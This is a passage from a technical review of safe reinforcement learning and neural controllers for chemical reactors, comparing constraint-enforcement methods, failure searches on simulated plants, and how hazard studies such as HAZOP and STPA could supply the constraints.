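Each pair $A_i, b_i$ describes one straight edge of the set, and $\hat{x}_{k+1}$ is the predicted state. If $J$ is zero or less, no disturbance in the range can push the reactor over any edge, and the action goes ahead. The reactor again stayed inside the set in all 10,000 episodes. When Bo and colleagues switched off the worst-case search, the reactor left the set in 28 of them.

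The range $W$ covers changes of up to 0.1 mol/L in the feed's concentration and 2 K in its temperature. One HAZOP row in the worked example has the feed arriving at 360 K, 10 K too hot, so the guarantee does not cover this fault. Only someone who had considered a broken feed heater would know to widen the range.

### Lyapunov constraints on an unstable reactor

A Lyapunov function works like a measure of height above the bottom of a valley. It is positive everywhere except at the target state, and if it always falls as the process moves, the process must end up at the target. Neto, Capron and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov-Based Constraints for Control of an Unstable Reactor*, built this idea into RL by using the functions the agent learns anyway. One is $Q(s,a)$, familiar from deep Q-learning, and the other is the value function $V(s)$, which estimates the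 total future reward from state $s$. They set

$$L(s) = -V(s), \qquad L(s,a) = -Q(s,a),$$

and constrained training so that $L$ stays positive and does not rise over time. This makes sense if the reward is a penalty for distance from the target, because the penalty still to come should shrink as the reactor approaches it.

The constraints were added to four standard RL algorithms, and each constrained version was compared with its ordinary version and with nonlinear MPC. All four earned higher rewards, with less overshoot and variation. These are measures of control quality, and the paper's abstract gives no violation rate.

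Less overshoot helps to keep a reactor below a temperature limit, but a falling Lyapunov function does not guarantee it. Take this function for the textbook reactor:

$$L = \left(\frac{T-350}{10}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{c-0.5}{0.1}\right)^2.$$

At 350 K and 0.8 mol/L, $L$ is 9. If the extra reactant then reacts and heats the tank to 371 K at 0.5 mol/L, $L$ falls to 4.4 even though the reactor has exceeded its 370 K limit. A designer could prevent this by allowing only states where $L$ is below 4, since none of those is hotter than 370 K. If $L$ always falls, those states form a control invariant set, so this is the first method with a different way of finding the region.

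*Control Lyapunov-Barrier Function-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Optimal Control* (2023) uses one value function that is meant to provide both stability and safety. Its neural networks learn from process data that indicate safe and unsafe operation. Someone has to classify the data as safe or unsafe, and a hazard study could inform that decision.

### Correcting an agent trained on records

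An agent trained offline, from recorded data, may propose poor actions in situations the records hardly cover. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, by researchers at Imperial College London and Shell, adds a correction after the agent has chosen. A second neural network, $\hat{c}(s,a)$, estimates the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The correction then moves the action a small step $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the cost fastest:

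$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\,\nabla_a \hat{c}(s,a).$$

The researchers restrict the network so that the cost is convex in the action. Any local minimum is then also a global minimum, so the correction cannot get stuck at a worse one.

The plant is a simulated one-cubic-metre reactor, loosely based on the polymerisation of vinyl acetate. The agent adjusts the initiator feed and the coolant temperature every 30 minutes. It has to start the reactor and switch between two product grades that need different temperatures and polymer concentrations. The training records came from 100 simulated runs of each task under PI controllers with randomly chosen settings.

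The researchers tested two kinds of agent. Behaviour cloning simply imitates the recorded actions, while implicit Q-learning uses the rewards in the records to work out which of those actions were better. In the scores below, 0 is the worst recorded run and 100 the best:

| Agent | Start-up | Grade change to 355 K | Grade change to 350 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
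| Behaviour cloning with correction | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning with correction | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

The correction greatly improved the weak agent's performance but made little difference to the strong agent's. In start-up, it slightly lowered the strong agent's average score but raised its worst score from 72.7 to 81.1, and the worst score may matter more for safety than the average.

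The researchers call the correction a safety layer, but the cost it reduces is the distance from the target temperature and polymer concentration:

$$c_t = |\text{polymer error}| + |\text{temperature error}|.$$

Like the simple temperature reward in the first section, this cost treats being too cold the same as being too hot. The correction made the imitating agent increase initiator faster, with some overshoot. It helped most in the change to 350 K, where the reactor is cooling and runaway is least likely. The researchers say the reactor stayed within safe bounds in the runs they plotted for that task, but they report scores rather than violation rates. They note that the cost could include limits on temperature, pressure or flow.

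One of their comparisons shows how much the recommended coolant temperature depends on the cost network. An ordinary network predicted the cost more accurately than the convex one, with an average error of 0.47 against 2.20. Yet the two often disagreed about which way to move the temperature, with the convex network consistently favouring colder coolant and the ordinary one tending towards warmer. An engineer could not have used accuracy on recorded data to decide which advice to follow.

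### Constrained Q-learning with tightened limits

An earlier method deals with the delay between an action and its consequence. Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, trained one network to estimate future reward, as in ordinary Q-learning, and another for each limit. The extra network predicts the worst violation still to come:

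$$\hat{g}_t = \max_{t' \ge t}\, g_{t'},$$

where $g$ is the amount by which the process exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 420 K and the temperature will go from 390 to 405, 424 and then 415 K. At 390 K the reactor is 30 K below the limit, but $\hat{g}$ is already +4. The agent picks the action with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

$$G_j(x,u) + b_j \le 0,$$

where $G_j$ is the network's prediction for limit $j$ and $b_j$ is a safety margin called a backoff. With a backoff of 10 K, the agent would have to plan for a peak of at most 410 K. Pan and colleagues adjusted the backoffs by repeated simulation until the desired share of batches stayed within the limits.

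They tested the method on a four-hour batch in a reactor with two reactions, one of which gives off heat. The temperature had to stay below 420 K and the volume below 800 litres, while several properties of the process varied at random:

| Controller | Batches that broke a limit | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained Q-learning with backoffs | 9% | 532 |
| Constrained Q-learning without backoffs | 44% | 680 |
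| Nonlinear MPC | 66% | 714 |

Tightening the limits reduced the amount of product by 22%. In the other test, on a tank of cyanobacteria that make a food colouring, it reduced violations from 82% to 1% and the amount of product by less than 2%. The amount of product lost by adding a margin therefore depends heavily on the process.

The 9% violation rate reflects the 10% target that Pan and colleagues set for this harder problem. All the violations were of the 420 K temperature limit, which exists "due to safety reasons". A plant running five such batches a day would exceed the limit about every other day. That might be tolerable if 420 K were an alarm setting with a wide safety margin above it, but unacceptable if a second reaction started at that temperature.

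The comparison with MPC is also less favourable to RL than it looks, because the MPC controller planned for the average values of the uncertain properties and had no backoffs. With similar margins, it would presumably have broken the limits less often and made less product.

These figures describe the agent after training. At the start of training in the cyanobacteria test, it chose 99% of its actions at random, so Pan and colleagues recommend using a process model for that stage. They also expect the agent to keep learning on the real plant, where its remaining violations would no longer be simulated.

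### Tuning a recipe

Operators run many batch processes from a recipe, a fixed series of steps such as "fill to this level, then heat to that temperature". Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, kept the recipe and let an RL agent choose the numbers in it. They used a detailed model of an industrial polymerisation reactor with a cooling jacket and an external heat exchanger.

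The recipe has three phases. In the first, the monomer feed increases at one rate until the reactor holds a certain mass. In the second, it increases at another rate until it reaches a maximum flow or a time limit passes. In the third, the remaining monomer reacts. In each phase the agent also sets the target temperature and the tuning of the controller that tracks it. The agent chooses 14 numbers per batch, whereas an agent that moved the valves directly would make hundreds of decisions.

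Both kinds of agent lost reward for breaking limits. The results differed sharply:

- Of 288 agents that controlled the reactor directly, only 58 finished all 50 test batches within five hours each. Only two of those broke limits in less than 5% of the states they visited. The best did so in 1.54%.
- The best recipe-tuning agent for each of three reward functions broke no limits in the 50 batches, and finished more than an hour sooner on average than a recipe with fixed, manually chosen numbers.

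With no violations in 50 batches, the true violation rate could be as high as about 6% of batches, at 95% confidence. Brandner and Lucia do not count violations during training, though even untrained agents performed acceptably because the recipe provided much of the control.

The agent cannot change the order of the steps. It chooses the number for one step, a counter moves to the next, and the process runs when the phase is complete. Brandner and Lucia argue that such a recipe should be safe if its numbers stay within a range that experts have certified. A HAZOP of the batch could supply that range by giving a minimum and maximum for each of the 14 numbers and a reason for each.

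It would also check the steps. For instance, according to the paper's recipe table, the feed is closed in the last phase, but according to the text, it runs at a constant rate until the batch ends. The difference matters a great deal if cooling fails during that phase.

### Distillation columns

A distillation column separates liquids by boiling. Vapour rises through a tall vessel and condenses at the top, and part of the liquid flows back down as reflux. The products leave at the top and bottom. RL and neural controllers for columns mostly aim at purity. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020) trained an agent to track purity targets on a simplified linear model. *Closed-loop training of static output feedback neural network controllers for large systems* (2024) trained neural controllers on a 25-stage column to keep the lighter component at 99% of the top product and 1%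 of the bottom product. It limited only how far the controller could move its inputs, explaining that the other limits follow naturally from the physics of the model. But the model assumes constant pressure, so it cannot simulate a column that overpressurises.

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) imposes process limits on the tank that feeds a column, not on the column itself. The agent controls the flow out of the tank, trying to keep it near the rate preferred for the column while the tank's level and the composition of the feed stay within bounds. The constraint is joint, so a run succeeds only if it respects every bound at every step, and the designer chooses the probability of success. This is stricter than setting a separate probability for each step. If a run has 100 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of a violation, about 63%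 of runs contain at least one violation.

The most thorough test of constraints on a column uses a language model instead of an RL agent. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) had the model choose purity targets every five minutes for a simulated 40-stage column. Before each change, a gate copied the simulation, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead and checked nine constraints. If any failed, the gate kept the last accepted targets. The method could also be used with an RL agent, because the gate only checks proposed targets.

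The gate reduced the worst errors considerably. After a 20% increase in feed at one operating point, the largest accumulated purity error fell from 11.46 to 0.77. But 534 of the 590 interventions in the main test occurred because a product specification lay exactly on a "safety" limit, so an ordinary target could count as unsafe. A column that was on specification failed the check because of a numerical error of about $10^{-8}$, so Rosenthal had to add a small tolerance.

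Two of the nine constraints are purity bounds, which protect the product's value. A hazard study would have listed them under a different loss from the other seven, and the designers could have handled them with a reward penalty instead.

### The Tennessee Eastman plant

Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher (2023), in *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller*, let an agent assist the conventional controller of the Tennessee Eastman benchmark plant. In residual policy learning, the agent adds a correction to the existing command:

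$$u = u_{\text{conventional}} + u_{\text{agent}}.$$

The agent starts training from the behaviour of an expert controller and explores around it. A separate model, a type of hidden Markov model, activates the agent only when it detects abnormal conditions.

"Safe" here mainly means staying close to a controller that engineers already trust. The abstract gives no violation rate, and the approach contains no explicit list of hazards. The approach should work well where the conventional controller is sound. In the propylene glycol reactor that Danko and colleagues simulated, however, the conventional control loop caused the dangerous oscillations, and an agent that explored only close to that loop's behavior might never have found how to stop them.

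The STPA control structure also needs to include the hidden Markov model, which switches the agent on and off. Switching it on too late, or off before the plant has recovered, is an unsafe control action regardless of what the agent has learned.

### Where the limits came from

None of these studies derives its constraints from a HAZOP or an STPA. Their sources are mixed:

| Study | Constraint | Source |
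|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues | 345 to 355 K | Researchers' choice, listed as a "physical constraint" |
| Neto and colleagues | $L$ positive and not rising | Control theory |
| *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning* | Distance from targets | Product grades and target temperatures |
| Pan and colleagues | Below 420 K | "Safety reasons", with no derivation |
| Pan and colleagues | Below 800 litres | Equipment limit |
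| Brandner and Lucia | Limits on accumulated feed and adiabatic temperature, among others | Earlier benchmark model |
| *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* | Tank level and feed composition | Equipment limit and needs of the column |
| Rosenthal | Nine bounds on purity, liquid, flows and valves | Product specifications, equipment limits and physical feasibility |
| Abbas and colleagues | Exploration near the expert controller | Researchers' choice |

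Bloor and colleagues note that constraints may represent safety limits, equipment capabilities or product quality. An RL algorithm treats all three alike, so the distinction is lost unless the designers record it.

A limit set without a hazard study may still be sensible. The 355 K limit is close to 355.4 K, the temperature at which 285 K coolant could no longer stop the textbook reactor in the worked example from heating at its normal concentration. Bo and colleagues do not give this as the reason, and it may be a coincidence. The reason matters because the most profitable steady state they found is at 354.98 K, just below the limit, so a plant manager would soon ask whether the reactor could run safely at 357 K.

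The adiabatic temperature is the constraint most like the product of a hazard study. It is the temperature the reactor would reach if it lost all cooling and the remaining monomer reacted, so it already contains a HAZOP deviation, "no cooling". The same idea applied to the textbook reactor gives

$$T_{\text{ad}} = T + 209.2\,c.$$

$T_{\text{ad}}$ is about 455 K in normal operation and about 509 K in the cold steady state, where 0.88 mol/L of feed remains unreacted. A limit of, say, 470 K on $T_{\text{ad}}$ would therefore rule out the cold steady state, which an ordinary maximum-temperature limit would allow.

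### What a limit on a variable cannot express

A limit of the form $g(x_t) \le 0$ gives the same answer whenever the state is the same, however the process got there. Some unsafe control actions depend on how it got there. The STPA example of a reactor with a catalyst valve and a water valve has several:

| Type of unsafe control action | Safety constraint | What a limit on the current state leaves out |
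|---|---|---|
| Not given | Computer opens the water valve whenever the catalyst valve is open | Whether the computer is still sending commands |
| Wrong order | Water valve opens before the catalyst valve | Which valve opened first, once both are open |
| Wrong time | Water valve opens within X seconds of the catalyst valve | How long the catalyst has been flowing |
| Wrong duration | Computer keeps opening the water valve until it is fully open | Whether a half-open valve is still moving |

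A temperature limit may catch some of these mistakes indirectly. If the water comes late, the reactor heats up, and a controller with a long enough prediction horizon will forecast the rise. But this works only for consequences that the model includes. Catalyst left in an unpurged pipe could poison a maintenance worker without changing any temperature in the simulation.

*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of constraint. It includes a process of four connected water tanks, where the safety constraints are upper and lower bounds on the states and inputs.

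### Will these methods enforce any constraint?

Researchers who develop these methods could reply that others should choose the constraints, and that their algorithms will enforce any constraint they are given. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) offers good support for this view. It defines a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action would take the process out of the largest safe set. Training an agent behind such a filter need not reduce performance more than safety itself requires, and the definition does not restrict what "safe" may mean.

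The two-valve reactor provides a test. Designers can turn its deadline into an ordinary limit by adding a timer $\tau$ to the state:

$$\tau_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \tau_t + \Delta t & \text{if catalyst is flowing and the water valve is not fully open} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constraint on the timer reading is then $\tau \le X$. Suppose X is 10 seconds, the controller acts every 6 seconds, and the water valve takes 5 seconds to open fully. The agent opens the catalyst valve at time zero and leaves the water valve shut. A shield that checks only the next step predicts a timer reading of 6 seconds and allows the action. At 6 seconds, it predicts a reading of 12 seconds and orders the water valve open, but the valve is not fully open until 11 seconds, one second past the limit.

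A control invariant set would prevent this. No action can meet the deadline from a state with 6 seconds on the timer and the valve still shut, so that state lies outside the set. The supervisor would reject the agent's choice at time zero and make it start opening the water valve immediately. The reply is correct in this case if the designers add the timer and the model includes the valve's opening time.

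Constraints on the order of steps can be handled similarly, by adding a record of completed steps to the state. Brandner and Lucia's step counter is such a record, and it needs only 14 values because the order never varies. If ten steps could happen in any order, the state would need ten yes-or-no entries, which have 1,024 combinations. An invariant set covering 10,000 cells of temperature and concentration would then grow to about ten million cells, which would be much harder to calculate but still possible in principle.

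The other methods adapt less easily. A Lyapunov function is hard to use for a process that must move away from its final state before returning. A batch tank starts empty, fills, and ends empty. If the function had to keep falling toward its value at the final level, the tank could never fill. Designers would need a separate function for each phase and a rule for switching between them.

The convex cost network has a different difficulty. For any two actions $a$ and $b$, convexity requires

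$$\hat{c}\left(s, \tfrac{a+b}{2}\right) \le \frac{\hat{c}(s,a) + \hat{c}(s,b)}{2}.$$

The network cannot represent a valve that is safe when shut and when fully open but dangerous halfway, because its rating for the half-open position is always at least as good as the average of its ratings for the other two.

Pan and colleagues' networks receive the time within the batch, so they could learn a rule such as "no feed after the third hour". A deadline such as "within ten minutes of adding catalyst" would need an extra timer, and also a faster controller, because theirs acts every 24 minutes. The polymerisation agent trained on records acts every 30 minutes. For any deadline shorter than the controller's interval, the plant needs an interlock or another fast device, whatever the agent learns.

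Checking proposals one at a time has a related weakness. Rosenthal found that the gate missed the start of a gradual failure in which the language model abandoned its purity specification. When the gate intervened later, it limited the damage but did not bring the column back to specification. Adding one line to the model's instructions prevented the failure in all ten repeat runs.

A missing command is harder still to handle, because most shields correct commands and a frozen computer sends none. The usual remedy is a watchdog, a separate timer that triggers a safe fallback when no command arrives. Watchdogs are simple and old, but an RL engineer working from a list of temperature limits would have no reason to add one, while an STPA analyst would have a reason after asking what happens if the controller does not open the water valve.

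Designers can also keep the sequence outside the agent's control. OSIsoft's *Shell AI Driven Autonomous Plant Operation for Shell Scotford*, a summary of an industry talk, describes an agent trained on a simulated separation column that has lost its feed. Conventional procedural automation handles the first steps and then hands over to the agent. The agent stabilises the column with all the condensed vapour flowing back down, and restarts the column when feed returns. Its performance was highly satisfactory in most tests on the operators' training simulator. This division is sensible because engineers can read and check a written procedure. It also adds a handover command, which belongs to neither the procedure's steps nor the column's limits and can come too early, too late or not at all.

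## Searching for failures of neural controllers on a simulated reactor

In falsification, a search algorithm runs a simulation, scores how close the controller came to breaking a stated requirement, and uses the score to choose the conditions for the next run. Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, tried four search algorithms on a simulated exothermic reactor. The algorithms made the reactor's conventional controller fail in almost every trial, but never found a failure in any of three RL controllers. RL's apparent advantage applies only to the requirement tested, which concerned the concentration in the tank during the last five seconds of a run.

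### The reactor and its controllers

The reactor is one of nine systems in a public benchmark that also includes a parking system, a steam condenser and a water tank. The model comes from *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of Exothermic Chemical Reactor*, an example for MathWorks' engineering software. A single reaction turns substance A into substance B in a stirred tank, and the controller sets the coolant temperature. It must lower the concentration of A from 8.57 to 2 kmol/m³, where the reactor is unstable and its temperature tends to run away.

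The feed contains 10 kmol/m³ of A at 298 K. At the start only 1.43 kmol/m³ has reacted, and the tank is 13 K warmer than the feed. At the end 8 kmol/m³ has reacted, which releases 5.6 times as much heat. If the coolant stayed at its initial 298 K, the tank would have to be at about 372 K to balance that heat. Between these two states the controller has to use up a lot of unreacted A without losing control of the temperature, much as in the start-up of the textbook reactor.

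The conventional controller is the nonlinear MPC supplied with the example. Song and colleagues trained the RL controllers with three standard algorithms (PPO, DDPG and TD3). They tried various reward functions and agent settings and kept the best, so the results are for selected agents rather than typical training runs.

### A requirement and its score

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements that involve time. The symbol $\Box_{[a,b]}$ means "at every moment from $a$ to $b$", and $\Diamond_{[a,b]}$ means "at some moment from $a$ to $b$". The reactor's requirement is

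$$\Box_{[25,30]}\,(|e| \le 0.5),$$

where $e$ is the difference between the measured concentration and its target, and time is in seconds. The robustness score is the smallest margin during that period:

$$\rho = \min_{25 \le t \le 30}\,\big(0.5 - |e(t)|\big).$$

A positive score means that the run met the requirement, and a negative one that it broke it. Suppose the target is 2 kmol/m³ and two invented runs give these concentrations:

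| Time (s) | Run 1 | Margin | Run 2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 2.62 | −0.12 |
| 26 | 2.22 | 0.28 | 2.41 | 0.09 |
| 27 | 2.15 | 0.35 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 28 | 2.09 | 0.41 | 2.14 | 0.36 |
| 29 | 2.05 | 0.45 | 2.07 | 0.43 |
| 30 | 2.02 | 0.48 | 2.03 | 0.47 |

Run 1 scores 0.20 and passes. Run 2 scores −0.12 and fails, although it is out of bounds only at the start. If a third run overheated badly at 18 seconds but had the same concentrations as run 1 from 25 seconds on, it would also score 0.20.

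The search algorithm looks for an input that makes the score negative. Simulated annealing, one of the four algorithms, makes a small change to the previous input and keeps the change if the score falls. If the score rises by $\Delta$, it still keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/\theta}$, which helps it move on from inputs that score lower than similar inputs but not lowest overall. With $\theta = 0.1$, it keeps a change that raises the score from 0.20 to 0.25 about 61% of the time. It gradually lowers $\theta$, and at 0.01 it keeps the same change less than 1% of the time.

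### The result

Song and colleagues ran each algorithm 30 times on each controller, with up to 300 simulations per trial:

| Search algorithm | Trials that broke the MPC | Average simulations needed | Trials that broke DDPG, PPO or TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Nelder-Mead | 28 of 30 | 56.7 | 0 |
| CMA-ES | 30 of 30 | 35.8 | 0 |
| Simulated annealing | 30 of 30 | 47.6 | 0 |
| SOAR | 30 of 30 | 50.5 | 0 |

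Each RL controller withstood 120 trials, or 36,000 simulations. The search varied one signal, a disturbance to the reactor's concentration. The researchers released their code, but the paper gives no numerical range for this disturbance, so a reader cannot tell whether the RL controllers coped with large disturbances or only small ones.

The MPC had several disadvantages. MathWorks deliberately put errors into its prediction model, which make it overestimate the reaction rate when the reactor is hot. The controller predicts only three seconds ahead and can change the coolant temperature by at most 5 degrees per half-second step. The RL agents presumably trained on the simulated plant and so had no comparable modelling error. A fairer test would give the MPC an accurate model, or train the agents on the inaccurate one and test them on the simulated plant.

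The choice of requirement also affected the result. In an earlier test with random inputs, the MPC had a small average error but a large maximum error, while the TD3 agent had the opposite. The robustness score depends only on the maximum error within its five-second window, so a requirement on the average error might have favoured the MPC.

The RL controllers may also have done well because the disturbance did not affect their inputs, which are listed as the feed's concentration and temperature, the coolant temperature and the target concentration. If that list is complete, the controllers receive no measurement of the temperature or concentration inside the reactor. A disturbance to that concentration then cannot cause a bad command, but the controllers also cannot respond to a runaway.

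### What an unbroken controller proves

The researchers interpret the zeros in two ways. In their paper, they conclude that falsification "fails to handle several AI-enabled CPS" (cyber-physical systems, meaning physical equipment under computer control). On *RQ2*, the benchmark's web page on these tests, they treat the reactor result as some evidence that the RL controllers perform well. They also suggest there that neural controllers make the score harder to minimise by giving it more local minima and abrupt changes.

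Other results from the benchmark show how easily a search can miss a failure. On an engine fuel controller trained with PPO, Global Nelder-Mead found a violation in all 30 trials, after an average of 6.8 simulations. Simulated annealing and SOAR found none in a combined 60 trials.

Song and colleagues also tested hybrid controllers on the reactor, including one that averaged the commands of the MPC and an RL controller. Three algorithms found no failure of this controller in 90 trials, but SOAR found one in its 30 trials, after 189 simulations. The paper's text nevertheless describes the controller as never falsified. The three RL controllers could have similarly rare failures.

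The 36,000 simulations do not bound the fraction of inputs that cause a violation, because the search concentrated on inputs similar to those it had already tried. The same number of independent random inputs would have given an upper bound of about one in 12,000, at 95% confidence. Even that bound would apply only to inputs within the chosen range, and it would not measure the chance of an accident.

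Falsification is more informative when it succeeds. The researchers say they searched for failures only in controllers that had passed 100 random simulations. If the reactor's MPC met that condition, the algorithms needed about 36 to 57 simulations to find a failure, after 100 random ones had found none. The researchers cannot have applied the condition to every controller, because the steam condenser's conventional controller failed on the first simulation of every trial.

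The hybrid tests also found a hazard in switching between controllers. When control switched at random between the MPC and an RL controller every second, the algorithms broke the requirement in 18 to 30 of 30 trials. They never broke it when control switched every 0.1 seconds. A rule that chose the controller based on the reactor's state still failed in 1 to 11 trials per algorithm. Designers who add a backup controller therefore need to test the switching as well as the two controllers.

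### Deviations outside the search

A HAZOP of this reactor would include many faults that the search did not cover. A tester could add some of them easily, while others would need a different model:

| Deviation | Change to the simulation |
|---|---|
| Temperature sensor reads low | Subtract an offset from the reading before the controller receives it |
| Coolant valve sticks | Hold the coolant temperature constant, whatever the controller commands |
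| Coolant flow stops | Remove the cooling term, since the model has no coolant flow |
| Feed too hot or too concentrated | Vary the model's two feed inputs |
| Wrong substance in the feed | Add the reactions it could cause |
| Stirrer stops | Replace the model, which assumes perfect mixing |
| Tank overfills | Replace the model, which assumes constant volume |

The MathWorks demonstration already includes sudden changes in the feed's concentration and temperature, so these would be a natural next test. Even a small sensor error matters, as the two-degree error in the worked example showed. A controller that never reads the sensor would be unaffected, but the error could still affect an interlock that relies on it.

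The benchmark has two other types of requirement, resilience and liveness, but Song and colleagues defined neither for the reactor. Under a resilience requirement, the system must recover within a set time after an upset. Under a liveness requirement, it must do something useful, which rules out a controller that stays safe by doing nothing. These requirements could have made the reactor test more demanding.

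### Later searches

*Mosaic* (2023) used the same reactor with DDPG and TD3 controllers and a new requirement, $\Box_{[27,30]}(|e| \le 0.35)$. The tolerance is smaller, but the period is two seconds shorter. An error of 0.4 at 28 seconds violates only the new requirement, while an error of 0.6 at 26 seconds violates only the original. Success rates for the two requirements are therefore not directly comparable. In the description accompanying the formula, the limit applies during the entire transition, which would be a much stricter test.

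*Mosaic* groups similar states from simulated runs into a simplified map, with 724 states for the DDPG controller and 323 for TD3. The map estimates how likely each state is to lead to a violation, and the search concentrates on inputs that the map marks as dangerous. The same map can also be used to monitor a running controller and switch to a conventional one when the risk is high. On this reactor, the designers would have to choose that backup carefully, because the MPC was the controller that failed in the earlier searches.

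*Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents Synthify, a tool that speeds up each trial by replacing the neural controller with a program of one or a few linear controllers that imitates it. On eight public control systems, Synthify's success rate was 83.5% higher than that of PSY-TaLiRo, an established tool, with the same number of trials. The program may differ from the network in the rare situations that matter, so testers should rerun any failure with the real controller.

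*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) includes a two-tank plant in its tests. Its decision-tree method found violations in 33 of 37 test cases across all the systems.

The most useful later comparison for the reactor result involves a steam condenser run by a recurrent neural network, which has an internal memory of earlier measurements. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, report these results, with the figures for other tools taken from a 2025 competition:

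| Method | Runs that found a failure | Simulations allowed per run |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 0 of 10 | 1,500 |
| Language model | 0 of 10 | 100 |
| FReaK | 10 of 10, after 45.1 simulations on average | 1,500 |

FReaK fits a linear model to the simulated runs, calculates which states that model can reach, and solves for the input with the lowest robustness. It needed about 45 simulations to find a failure that 15,000 random simulations had missed. Song and colleagues had found no failures in their own three RL controllers for a steam condenser, but those were different networks, tested against a different requirement. Running FReaK on the reactor's RL controllers would show whether their results so far depend on the search algorithm.

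The language model's failure on the condenser was an exception. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave the model the names of the inputs and outputs, the requirement, and the time at which each earlier run came closest to violating that requirement. The model ranked first or joint first on 14 of 21 requirements, and for several it found a violation on its first attempt. In one test a car must stay below a certain speed, and the model could infer from the names that full throttle was worth trying. On a chemical plant it might likewise start with hot feed and warm coolant.

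### Requirements from a hazard study

Song and colleagues took their requirements from each model's documentation. For the reactor, MathWorks asks for accurate tracking of the target concentration but does not specify the 0.5 tolerance, which the researchers appear to have chosen themselves. Later studies mostly reuse published benchmarks and apparently had no hazard study of a neural controller on a chemical process to draw on. RL-STPA's perturbation tests on a drone come closest, but they sample a grid of disturbances rather than minimising a robustness score.

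A HAZOP row would translate fairly directly into a search for failures. The deviation gives the input to vary, its causes suggest how far to vary it, and the consequence gives the requirement to test. For "more feed temperature" on the textbook reactor, the search could vary the feed temperature between 350 and 360 K and look for violations of $\Box(T \le 370)$.

Temporal logic can also express STPA constraints that involve deadlines. For the reactor with a catalyst valve and a water valve, one such constraint could be

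$$\Box\big(v_{\text{catalyst}} > 0 \;\rightarrow\; \Diamond_{[0,10]}\, v_{\text{water}} \ge 95\big),$$

where both values are the percentage by which a valve is open. Whenever the catalyst valve is open, the water valve must be at least 95% open at some moment within the next ten seconds. If the catalyst valve is fully open and the water valve gets only to 80%, the score is −15. If the simulation recorded valves only as open or shut, the score would have just two values, and the search would get no hint that it was close to a failure.

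Thermal runaway causes a similar difficulty. The start-up rule for the textbook reactor, which switches to cold coolant when the thermometer shows 345 K, survived either of two faults but not both. The table scores it against the 370 K limit and against a second requirement, that the coldest coolant must always be able to stop the heating. The second score is minus the heating rate with that coolant, in K/min:

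| Fault | Score for the 370 K limit | Score for the cooling requirement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | About 14 |
| Thermometer reads 2 K low | 23 | About 4 |
| Coolant arrives 3 seconds late | About 22 | Just below 0 |
| Both | Below 0 | Far below 0 |

Each fault alone looks almost harmless when judged by the temperature limit, so the limit does little to guide a search toward combining them. The cooling requirement shows that each fault brings the reactor close to the point of no return. The late coolant also violates this requirement, even though the reactor recovers, so engineers would have to decide whether they want a rule that strict.

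A hazard study would produce many requirements, and combining them into one score can hide some of them. Suppose a run peaks at 365 K, 5 K below its 370 K limit, while its concentration comes within 0.1 kmol/m³ of a separate limit. The combined score is the smaller number, 0.1, so only concentration guides the search until the temperature is within 0.1 K of its limit. Dividing each margin by the typical variation in that quantity would help. Shi and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a search keeps breaking the easiest requirement and rarely tests the rest. Synthify therefore targets one requirement at a time, sometimes chosen at random, and its failures covered 137.7% more of the separate requirements than PSY-TaLiRo's did.

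## How realistic the plants and hazards were

Failure searches, training and shields can cover only the accidents that the simulator can produce. Most simulated plants in this literature are far simpler than the plants they represent, and most of their hazards are excessive temperatures.

### The cases side by side

The table compares six of the studies. Its last column shows which of these five steps each study completed: (1) finding hazards systematically, (2) deriving constraints, (3) enforcing them on a learned controller, (4) testing on a simulated chemical plant, and (5) returning the findings to the hazard study.

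| Study | Plant | Source of hazards, and who studied them | Faults simulated | Protective layers modelled | Controller | How constraints were enforced | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marques and Alvarez | Styrene reactor; number of states not reported | Three HAZOP deviations; team not reported | Hot feed, strong initiator, hot coolant | Not reported | MPC | Limit in the economic optimiser | 1, 2, 4 |
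| Agbo and Mehrpouyan | Tennessee Eastman; 50 states | STPA-SafeSec; plant team not reported | Feed composition, cooling-water temperature, drifting reaction rates | Automatic shutdown | Conventional | Not enforced, only checked for conflicts | 1, parts of 2 and 4 |
| Danko and colleagues | Propylene glycol reactor | HAZOP deviations, examined by the researchers with simulation software | Four changes in feed | Cooling control loop | PI | No added constraint | 1, 4, 5 |
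| *RL-STPA* | Delivery drone | Adapted STPA, by the method's developers | Wind, extra trees | Not a process plant | RL | Reward penalty | 1, 2, 3, part of 5 |
| Bo and colleagues | Textbook reactor; 2 states | Limits the researchers chose; no hazard study | Small changes in feed | None | RL | Reward penalty and supervisor | 3, 4 |
| Song and colleagues | MathWorks reactor; 2 states | Target-tracking requirement; no hazard study | Disturbed concentration | None | MPC and RL | Reward only | 4 |

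Each link appears in at least two rows, but no row has all five. Marques and Alvarez did not use a learned controller, and *RL-STPA* does not involve a chemical plant. Bo and colleagues did not do a hazard study, and neither did the designers of the runaway agents from Pannonia, because both groups knew in advance which hazard they wanted to avoid.

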